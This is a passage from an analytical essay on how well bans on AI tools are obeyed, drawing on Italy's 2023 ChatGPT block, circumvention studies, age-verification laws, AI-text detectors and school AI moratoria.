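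Disobedience may also have done more to end bans than employers admit. NBC San Diego cites a survey by the security company ExtraHop in which many businesses said that staff used restricted AI tools anyway. A company that gives up on an ignored rule has little reason to announce it, and "employee demand" could include people who were already using ChatGPT in secret. JPMorgan's total of 200,000 accounts doesn't show how many of their owners had already been using AI secretly, or how many stopped using public chatbots once they had an approved one.

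The bank could probably find out, because its divisions received LLM Suite at different times. It could compare how often each division's staff tried to reach public chatbots from company computers before and after they got access. If the attempts fell sharply as soon as a division had the internal tool, the tool was reducing attempts that the ban alone had not prevented.

New York could collect similar records before it decides what to do with its moratorium. If the city started counting attempts to open chatbots on school networks now, and surveyed students anonymously about what they use at home, officials in 2027 would have the figures that Banks and de Blasio lacked when they lifted their bans.

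## Whether the results hold for whole countries

Teachers and managers can see at least some of what happens under their rules, but governments can't watch people in the same way. National bans on AI and social media therefore usually apply to the companies that supply a service, and a user who gets round one commits no offense. Such a ban also reaches places that a school filter can't, including a parent's computer in the evening. Compliance could be better or worse than in a school, and there are examples of both.

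### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry. On March 30 its president issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed the service there.

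The leak prompted the inquiry, but the order was based on broader suspicions. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority thought OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

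Most of these harms depend little on how many Italians use ChatGPT. A model trained on someone's personal data affects that person even if they never use it. The break-even ratio is based on the number of users, so it leaves out most of what the Garante wanted, which was for OpenAI to change its practices.

OpenAI's executives met the authority by video on April 5. Six days later, the authority issued *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023), which set out nine measures. It promised to suspend the block once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by April 30. OpenAI told the authority on April 28 that it had done so, and *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported the service's return the same day.

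OpenAI had published an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data, and linked to its privacy policy from the home, log-in and sign-up pages. European users got a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking OpenAI to delete it, and another form let users keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI also changed its legal basis for training from its contract with users to "legitimate interest", a ground in European law that doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object. New users had to enter a date of birth. The site turned away anyone under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed.

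Some of these changes did less than the order required. The authority had asked for a way to correct false statements about people, or to delete the data where correction was impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and that people could send in requests. The age check relied on the birth year users entered, so a 12-year-old could pass it by entering an earlier one.

The last two measures, due after the service returned, went less smoothly. OpenAI was supposed to agree on the content of a public information campaign with the Garante. Instead it gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers without asking the Garante, which objected. In September 2023, OpenAI said it would use an outside company, Yoti, for the stricter age checks. Yoti can estimate a person's age from a selfie or check an identity document.

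Even so, Italy is the best evidence here that a temporary ban can make suppliers change their products. The regulator named its conditions, and 17 days later the company reported that it had met seven of them, whereas it is hard to tell whether New York's moratorium influenced Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union. Italy's order was also easy to enforce because one company controlled access. A school district can put similar pressure only on companies that sell to schools, and a student's free ChatGPT account doesn't depend on the district's business.

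Italy might not be able to repeat this against OpenAI. When the Garante blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no recognized base in the European Union, so each country's regulator could act for itself. Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the information campaign and the lack of age checks. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The court held that the Irish regulator had to lead the case once it had recognized the subsidiary.

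### What the block did to programmers

Many programmers share their code publicly on GitHub, a site that time-stamps every change. Three studies used these records and difference-in-differences to compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe, and each reached a different answer.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared how often about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France published releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Among users who listed a company or other organization on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day was about 2.4%. On the first two working days of the block, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in Italy relative to the other countries. Over the next three working days, Kreitmeir and Raschky could no longer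 detect a difference.

The finding that output fell by half is fragile. Releases are rare, so the margin of error is wide, running from a fall of roughly a tenth to a fall of nine-tenths. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity, each for users with and without a listed organization, and only this one of the eight results was statistically significant. Users' total activity on GitHub didn't fall.

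The paper also found signs that Italians tried to get around the block. On its first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale of relative interest, than the estimated level without the block. The increase faded over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians who used its unlisted entry points, called bridges, rose by about 10% over the week, while the number who used its ordinary entry points barely changed. Bridges are harder for a website to recognize and refuse, so people trying to reach ChatGPT would have had a reason to prefer them.

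Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost two days finding a way round the block and then carried on as before. The timing fits that explanation, but people may instead have searched for a VPN, found it a nuisance and worked without ChatGPT, which was only four months old. Search data don't show who succeeded in getting round the block. None of these studies measured how many Italians used ChatGPT before and during the block, so we can't calculate a break-even ratio for the best-known national AI ban.

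Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the block with the first four after it began. Instead of looking at releases alone, it used a broader measure of whether a programmer had produced anything that day. The block had no detectable overall effect on this measure, with a margin of error from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. Italians did close fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that users file on a project.

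Surprisingly, less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became 8 or 9% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code they couldn't recognize as faulty, but say it may just have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it, and matched Italians with similar users abroad. It measured output by counting new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. Output fell by 6.4% over the whole block and by 8.7% in its first week. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Overall output returned to its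 earlier level after ChatGPT came back.

### Why the estimates disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to time, arguing that four days are too few to capture work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. The short window can't be the whole explanation, because their estimate for the first week covers nearly the same days as the 2024 paper and shows the larger fall.

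The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A yes-or-no measure of whether a programmer produced anything that day misses a drop from five changes to two. The first paper's estimate was probably the largest because a release is the last step in a long process, and two disrupted days can easily delay it. However, when Kreitmeir and Raschky switched to counting actions in their second paper, beginners still did more during the block.

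The estimate also depends on the baseline. Bonabi and colleagues compared the block with the previous eight weeks. At the start of that period, Italian programmers were about 6% more productive, relative to the matched users, than in the week just before the block. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is as large as the effect they report. Their weekly figures imply a fall in productivity of about 4% if the baseline is only the last four weeks before the block. The two teams also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner, and the block began in the week before Easter, when people in different countries take different days off.

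The two papers also disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues are probably right that neither had reached Europe, since they give the launch dates. GitHub Copilot was still available, and Bonabi and colleagues checked whether programmers had switched to it by comparing projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with the rest. Output fell by about 5% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. The smaller drop in the first group is consistent with programmers switching to Copilot, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

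My reading of the three papers would be a modest overall loss, probably well under 10%, with the effect on beginners unresolved.

 

The loss also gives a rough idea of *b*, though programmers probably gain more from chatbots than most workers in the Danish survey did. A national block may also be more effective at work than at home because, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices.

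### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, but people in China, Russia and Iran had no ordinary access to it in its early years. OpenAI didn't offer the service there, and opening an account required an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether this kept scientists from using ChatGPT.

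They couldn't observe use directly, so they inferred it from word choice. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish each one, and trained a classifier on the two versions. It learned to recognize words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "intricate", and others that it tends to remove. They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them. The preprints came from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and from arXiv, which is mostly physics, mathematics and computer science.

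By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 12.6% of abstracts as written with ChatGPT's help. The share was about 22% for preprints from China and 11% for those from countries with legal access. After adjusting for field and month, use over the whole period to March 2024 was higher in countries where access was barred, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2.2 points on arXiv.

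The evidence from ChatGPT's first ten weeks is weaker. That period matters because ChatGPT had no major rival yet, so any AI writing almost certainly came from it. In biology and medicine, there was no gap between the two groups of countries. On arXiv, use was 2.1 points lower where access was barred, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The ban probably didn't cause it, because the classifier had already flagged 1.7 points fewer arXiv abstracts from those countries before ChatGPT existed, when nearly every flag must have been a false alarm. But so few scientists were using ChatGPT in those weeks that a moderate deterrent effect could have gone unnoticed.

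More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so this is mostly a result about Chinese scientists. They may have wanted ChatGPT more because they publish in a foreign language and it writes fluent English. In that case the ban could have cut their use substantially and still left it higher than elsewhere. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use in the barred countries was again no different at first and 2.2 points higher over the whole period. That makes it less likely that the ban had a large effect the comparison missed, though South Korean and Chinese scientists may still differ in how much pressure they face to publish.

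Legal alternatives don't explain the early part of the gap, which appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023. After that, some of the AI writing in Chinese preprints may have been legal.

Bao and colleagues describe a market that made evasion easy. People in barred countries could buy ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable internet addresses, or connect through an intermediary's server. One person with the skill to get past the block can therefore serve thousands without it. A determined country can make selling these services riskier, but OpenAI was only refusing connections, so a seller in another country had little to fear from it.

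Scientists are also unusually likely to evade a ban, since many are comfortable with technical workarounds and a well-written paper in English can advance their careers. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that workers in other industries may be less motivated to do so. Their method also covers only abstracts, so if scientists with legal access used ChatGPT more for other tasks, such as coding, the comparison would understate their use.

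### When inconvenience is enough

Most people want a banned service less than these scientists wanted ChatGPT. In an experiment published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to a tool for getting past China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on the foreign news sites it unblocked.

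The cost of the tool therefore didn't explain why these students weren't reading the news. Chen and Yang gave some of them a temporary incentive to read it, and those students kept reading after the incentive ended. Their knowledge and political views also changed. Demand had been low because the students had grown up without these sites and didn't know what they offered.

Suddenly blocking something people already use can instead increase their access to censored information. In September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram overnight. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that roughly half of Instagram's active users in mainland China stopped posting, but millions of people obtained VPNs. Many of them then also joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and began to read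 about politics.

If about half of Instagram's users dropped out, the break-even ratio was about 2, close to the figures for German students told not to use their phones and for Danish workers under an AI ban. By the censors' own standards, though, the people who stayed did more harm than before, because the VPNs they used to reach Instagram also gave them access to every other blocked site. This is one of the few cases where researchers have observed *k* rising as a direct result of a ban. A teenager who installs a VPN to reach a chatbot also gets past whatever else the filter was blocking.

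The two Chinese studies are consistent if habit drives circumvention. People will then put up with a ban on a service they have never used, but many will look for a way around a ban on one they use every day. Italy blocked ChatGPT when few people had used it for more than a few months, and the same order would probably meet more resistance now. Habit may also matter in schools. A rule that keeps chatbots away from seven-year-olds resembles the censorship that the Beijing students had grown up with, while a rule for 16-year-olds who already use one every night is more like the Instagram block. If so, New York's ban should meet less resistance than the one in Los Angeles, which includes high school students.

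### Age limits on social media and pornography

Australia has gone furthest in applying an age limit to something people use every day. Since December 10, 2025, ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. As in Italy, the law applies to the supplier, so a platform that fails to comply risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty.

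In January 2026 the Australian government announced that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so this is nearly two accounts per child. The companies clearly acted, but the number of closed accounts doesn't measure how many children stopped using the platforms. Some of the accounts may have been duplicates or dormant. A child who lost one could open another with a false birth date or borrow a parent's, and anyone can still watch YouTube without signing in. To estimate *c*, researchers need to ask children what they use, or measure it on their devices, before and after the law.

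Even a large fall in use wouldn't establish that Australian teenagers were better off, just as less phone use in the studies of locked pouches didn't necessarily mean higher test scores. Australia's law covers evenings and weekends, which school phone rules don't, so it is a better test of whether the harm comes from use outside school. But the law took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers will have to look abroad for a comparison group.

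Age checks on pornography show substitution more clearly. Louisiana began requiring pornographic sites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023, and many other American states followed. Because the laws started at different times, David Lang, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues could compare Google searches in states with and without them in a 2025 study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* In the three months after a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that ignored the law rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

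These percentages start from different totals, so they don't show that the two changes cancelled out. Searches also come from adults as well as minors, and some adults may go elsewhere because they don't want to upload an identity document. But the direction of the changes is a problem for the laws' supporters. A site that ignores an age-verification law may well be careless about other rules, in which case the people who switched are worse off than before, and *k* in the break-even ratio has risen above 1 even though nobody set out to hide anything.

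Britain required similar checks nationwide from July 2025. According to Ofcom, the communications regulator, daily use of VPN apps more than doubled within weeks. By late autumn it had fallen a good deal, though not to its earlier level. The initial surge resembles the Italian one, and in both countries first-week figures would have exaggerated how many people kept up the effort. The British figures don't separate users under 18 from adults.

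A national age limit on chatbots would probably run into the same problem as these laws. The biggest companies would comply, as OpenAI did in Italy, and some of their younger users would move to a service that didn't. How many moved would depend on whether the alternatives were as good and as easy to find. The Italian block is weak evidence on this because Italians had few other chatbots to use in April 2023.

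## How AI differs from the earlier technologies

A student who loses access to one chatbot today can open another, or run one on a laptop with no internet connection, so Italy's block on ChatGPT probably understates how much switching a ban would cause now. Other differences between AI and phones, calculators or Wikipedia matter if they change how many people obey a ban, how much harm is done by those who secretly break it, or what people give up by obeying. Not all of these differences count against bans.

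### What a teacher can see

A teacher can usually spot a phone and can compare text copied from Wikipedia with the original, but a chatbot's paragraph looks like any other and has no original. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism software, writes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a matched sentence and a publication date used to settle a disciplinary hearing. An AI-text detector gives only a score estimating whether a chatbot wrote the passage.

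Goldbach calls these detectors unreliable and cites a 2023 test in which seven of them wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers, but the best detectors are now far better. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on some 36,000 documents. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI, and so did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 English texts by people, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the paper also reports a finding unfavorable to the company, that a general-purpose model could do the job for less than a tenth of Pangram's price.

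Schools can still get bad results by buying a weaker AI detector or reading a good one's results carelessly. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) scored Pangram at 0.98 for accuracy and GPTZero at 0.91. Originality.ai caught more AI text but also mislabeled more human writing as AI. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero rarely labels a person's essay "AI", but its error rate rises about tenfold if schools also count "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI.

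AI detectors miss AI-written text much more often than they wrongly flag human writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of AI models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. An earlier version of the detector Pangram flagged one of 5,000 original abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Rewrites of a person's own work, like these, are harder to catch than an essay that a chatbot writes from scratch.

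Students can also buy "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to get it past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested one on AI rewrites of 642 abstracts, after which the detectors Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4%. Before humanizing, Pangram had flagged 64 to 80% of the abstracts that AI had only polished, and GPTZero 38 to 49%. A student who uses AI only to tidy their prose is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the essay and then disguises it. However, the polishing instructions required some rewriting, not just grammar corrections, and the researchers didn't check whether the disguised text still made sense. A garbled essay may get a poor grade even if it isn't flagged.

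A complete ban on AI writing is easier to police than a rule that allows some help, because flagging an AI-polished essay is a false accusation only if the rule permits polishing.

Some institutions already act on these flags. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran Pangram on every submission to its 2026 position paper track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. The hidden phrases at ICML caught about 1% of reviews. A detector can find text that hidden phrases miss, but the gap between these rates doesn't measure how much, because submitters and reviewers had different rules and reasons to use AI.

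False accusations are a greater risk with AI than with phones, because a teacher can see a phone in a student's hand. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F for supposedly AI-generated work and won on appeal. Another student has sued the University of Michigan over a punishment for AI use (Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use*, 2026). The break-even ratio leaves out the harm of false accusations, because that harm falls on people who obeyed the rule. Suppose that 378,000 students, the number under the Los Angeles ban, each wrote ten essays a year without AI. A detector that wrongly flagged one essay in 5,000 would produce about 750 false accusations a year, each of which could lead to a hearing.

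Judging by visibility, a rule against AI in homework should work less well than a classroom phone ban but better than Middlebury's rule on Wikipedia. Middlebury's professors could see only what students cited in footnotes, while a detector can often recognize pasted AI text that a student doesn't disclose. Putting a chatbot's answer in one's own words used to leave no trace. Desai and colleagues also tested this, using stories people wrote from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as AI's in 98% of the stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Plots may be easier to recognize than the argument of a school essay, because thirty students answering the same question will have similar ideas without any help.

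### AI inside other software

In September 2026, the Los Angeles school district's head of technology and chief academic officer told board members that no student would be able to use generative AI on district devices, Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Douglas Le, the interim chief information officer, added that the district could track AI use on a student's own device if the student was logged in to a school account. These assurances covered devices and accounts, but the trouble came from software the district wanted to keep, above all Google Search.

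In August, Google said that its Gemini chatbot was now on for many pupils who used Google Classroom, its system for assigning and collecting schoolwork. In early November it announced that it would turn off both Gemini and its search tools for schools by default and let administrators turn each one on. But students at a school that banned AI would lose search as well, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). "Search and AI are deeply integrated," Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times.

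At a committee meeting on Friday, November 13, Los Angeles board member Kelly Gonez called this a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, 2026). By Monday, AI summaries no longer appeared in search results on the district's laptops, probably because the district had used another company's tool to remove them. Fairfax County, Virginia, built its own plug-ins to remove the summaries. Chicago's schools told Google they would rather lose its search engine than accept the AI (TechSpot, *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search*, 2026).

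The technical problem was evidently manageable, since a district with hundreds of thousands of students solved at least this part of it over a weekend. The commercial problem is harder, because Google can withdraw a search engine that teachers rely on, whereas Apple had no say in whether a school locked up iPhones. In the break-even formula, *b* now includes ordinary web search as well as any good the chatbot did. AI bans in schools will therefore probably be harder to maintain than phone bans were, and more of them will probably end in a deal with the supplier.

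AI companies also depend on schools, however. Google switched Gemini on for many pupils, then switched it off by default within about three months, and the two largest districts announced their bans in between. Google said it wanted to give schools more choice, and no public evidence shows how much the bans contributed. Still, Clancy, the New York parent leader, had this change in mind when she told Klein that restricting AI could push companies to remove the worst features from their products.

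When AI search summaries are blocked, students still find AI-written text on websites. Stanford professor Victor Lee expected "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which someone asks whether a program counts as AI. THE Journal's *Stop Asking Whether Students Can Use AI* (2026) argued that the line between using and not using AI had become hard to draw. No earlier ban had this problem to the same degree, because students knew when they were using a banned technology such as a phone.

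### What the rule-breaker gains

A student who sneaks a look at a phone is entertained for a few minutes but still has to do the work, whereas a chatbot can do the work for them. England's university regulator, the Office for Students, published research in November 2026 based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. Goldbach quotes its conclusion that students could complete many assessments "to a high standard using AI tools" with little engagement, sometimes in minutes. Workers also use AI for the main tasks of their jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026) surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026 and found that AI use was highest for writing, data analysis and similar tasks, which make up most of the job for many office workers.

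This should lower compliance, as critics of bans expect, but the effect looks modest so far. The break-even ratio was a little over 2 for the signs against phones in the Trier experiment, and between 2 and 3 for AI bans in Denmark, without adjusting for workers who hid their use. Section's survey implies a lower ratio for AI, about 1.5, still well above 1. But chatbots saved Danish users less than 3% of their work hours in 2024, and a tool that saved a whole day each week would tempt more people to break a ban.

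Not everyone uses a tool, even when it is useful. Bick and colleagues asked workers about the most important tasks in their occupations. For most of these tasks, fewer than half of the people who did the task used AI for it, and the share never exceeded 70%. Clerical workers used AI less than forecasts of its usefulness would suggest, possibly because of rules on compliance and data privacy.

One survey result favors bans. Workers whose circumstances made them more likely to use AI on the job were also more likely to use it outside work, which suggests that people carry the habit from one place to another. If children do the same, a school that never introduces them to chatbots may slightly reduce their use at home, as Chancellor Samuels hoped. But a teenager who picked up the habit at home will also bring it to school.

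### Lost practice and leaked data

An AI ban should help each student who actually complies more than a phone ban does. Phones harm learning by taking attention, and the pouch studies found that taking them away did little for test scores. Students without phones can still be distracted by laptops or friends. But a student who has an essay due and can't use a chatbot must write it, copy it from someone or hand in nothing, and writing it is the practice the ban is meant to protect.

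Students may also lose more from a ban on AI than from a ban on phones. Some trials of AI tutors found gains in learning, which nobody claimed for scrolling through videos in class. A ban on AI could therefore do both more good and more harm, and the near-zero average effect of locking phones in pouches is a poor forecast of either.

The harm from AI also lasts longer than the harm from phones. Students' attention returns soon after the phone goes away, but a child who had a chatbot write every paragraph for two years will still have missed that practice after the chatbot is taken away. Teachers may not notice until the child takes a test without the chatbot.

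Data leaks are different because one employee who pastes in the wrong file can do all the damage. A ban can still reduce the risk even if some workers keep using the chatbot in secret. Suppose that 60 workers use a public chatbot and that each has a 1% chance in a year of leaking something serious. The chance of at least one leak is about 45%. If a ban leaves 20 hidden users who are no more careless than before, the chance falls to about 18%. If each hidden user is three times as likely to leak, the chance is back to about 45%, so the break-even ratio is still about 3. An employer with valuable enough secrets may find even 18% too high, and would need to block access or provide a safe tool instead of relying on a memo.

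### Models that change faster than schools can measure

Any benefits of phone bans took time to appear. In Florida, suspensions rose at once, but test scores rose only in the second year. New York's coalition will make its recommendations in April 2027, seven months after the city's ban began. If AI bans follow Florida's pattern, the coalition will by then have seen the harm from enforcement but few of the benefits.

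Waiting longer for results creates a different problem, because the models change in the meantime. Nakajima and Mizuno counted 14 versions of OpenAI's main text models between June 2023 and August 2026, or about one every three months. If a district waited two years for the results of a ban, they would apply to a chatbot about eight versions old. Tests of detectors go out of date too. On September 30, 2026, before Nakajima and Mizuno's paper appeared, Pangram retired the version they had tested. A teacher who tried a chatbot as a detector in 2024 was right to give up on it, but would be wrong to do so now. In tests by Desai and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged both the wording and the ideas of a text 27% of the time, against 91% for the best current models.

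Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer in Los Angeles, told Dale (2026) that AI was an emerging technology and that the district would "continue to be adaptive as needed". That is sensible, but a rule that changes every few months isn't in place long enough to show results after two years.

AI's rapid change makes any forecast of the effects on learning less certain, including forecasts based on AI's own record, but it doesn't make a ban more or less likely to work. Evidence about children goes out of date more slowly than evidence about the tools. If New York gave its fifth graders the same supervised writing test every year, without AI, the scores would stay comparable even as chatbots changed.

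### Approved tools and models that run at home

An employer that bans a public chatbot can supply a private one, as JPMorgan did, and a school can allow a tutor that withholds answers. Calculators also have an approved substitute, since examiners accept a limited model, the TI-84 Plus, in place of a better tool. Phones offered little like this, since a school could hardly hand out approved phones. A good substitute makes people more willing to obey a ban on the original and to accept it as permanent. Bans on particular AI products should therefore work better than bans on AI as a whole.

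Open-weight models make bans harder to enforce. Their developers publish the model files, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run a copy. Someone using one at home has no account for a company to close, and their use doesn't pass through a network filter. Italy's order worked because OpenAI controlled access, but a similar order against a downloaded model would have nobody to address. Muse-Glimmer, the model whose rewrites Pangram missed most often, is open-weight, although rewrites by other open-weight models were much easier to catch.

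For now, the ability to run AI models on one's own computer matters more to governments than to schools. A fourteen-year-old who wants help with an essay can open a free website on a phone more easily than install a model. The people with a reason to run their own models are programmers, companies and anyone a national ban has cut off from the websites. A country that bans chatbots today should expect a lower break-even ratio than Italy would have had in 2023.

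### Whether every technology seems unprecedented

People who think AI will turn out like the calculator reply that calculators and the web also seemed unprecedented. Teachers picketed over calculators in 1986, and Waters' students at Middlebury could look up an error about the Jesuits faster than any earlier class. Each time, critics gave reasons why the new tool was different, and schools adjusted.

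The reply is a fair warning against trusting a feeling of novelty. It is weaker evidence that AI will be harmless, because people who make this argument choose their examples from technologies still in everyday use. Shoe shops once X-rayed children's feet to check the fit, but American states began to ban the machines in the 1950s, and nobody now cites them as a panic that people got over. Schools also adjusted to calculators partly by restricting them, by setting some exam papers that pupils still had to do by hand.

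AI looks much like the earlier technologies in how people respond to bans, with a break-even ratio near those for phones at work and Instagram in China. Its effect on learning looks different. Practice with an unrestricted chatbot hurt students' unaided work in the Turkish trial, while several decades of studies found that practice with calculators mostly didn't. The chatbot result comes from a single trial, but the older bans are still a better guide to whether people will obey an AI ban than to how it will affect them.

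### Bans on using AI and bans on building it

Every ban compared so far tried to stop people from using a tool that already existed. Some people want to ban the development of more powerful AI, and past bans on phones and calculators provide very little evidence about how such a ban would work.

A ban on use has to change the behavior of thousands or millions of people, most of them out of sight. A ban on building the most advanced models would apply to a small number of companies, which need huge quantities of specialized chips and data centers that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and visit the data centers, so violations should be easier to find than a student's use of a chatbot.

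But a single violation could matter far more. The break-even ratio assumes that harm adds up person by person, so a ban obeyed by two-thirds of users removes a good part of it. If nine of ten companies stopped but the tenth built a dangerous model, the ban might only delay the harm. A company would also gain much more by breaking the ban than a student gains from a finished essay. And as companies find cheaper ways to train models, chips and buildings become a less reliable sign of who is training them. Italy's order to OpenAI is the closest past case, since it bound one supplier, which complied within weeks. However, Italy asked OpenAI to add privacy notices and an age check, not to give up its next product.

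Both sides in that debate have mostly looked elsewhere for precedents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes among the technologies that society had paused. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked the proposal by imagining the Catholic Church in 1440 calling for a six-month moratorium on the printing press. Cloning is the closer match to training AI systems in one respect, because few laboratories could attempt it and regulators knew where they were, but it did not have millions of customers waiting for it. A ban on using AI would be more like a ban on the printing press. Within a few decades there were printers in more than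 200 European towns, and any of them could set up with a press, some metal type and a few workers.
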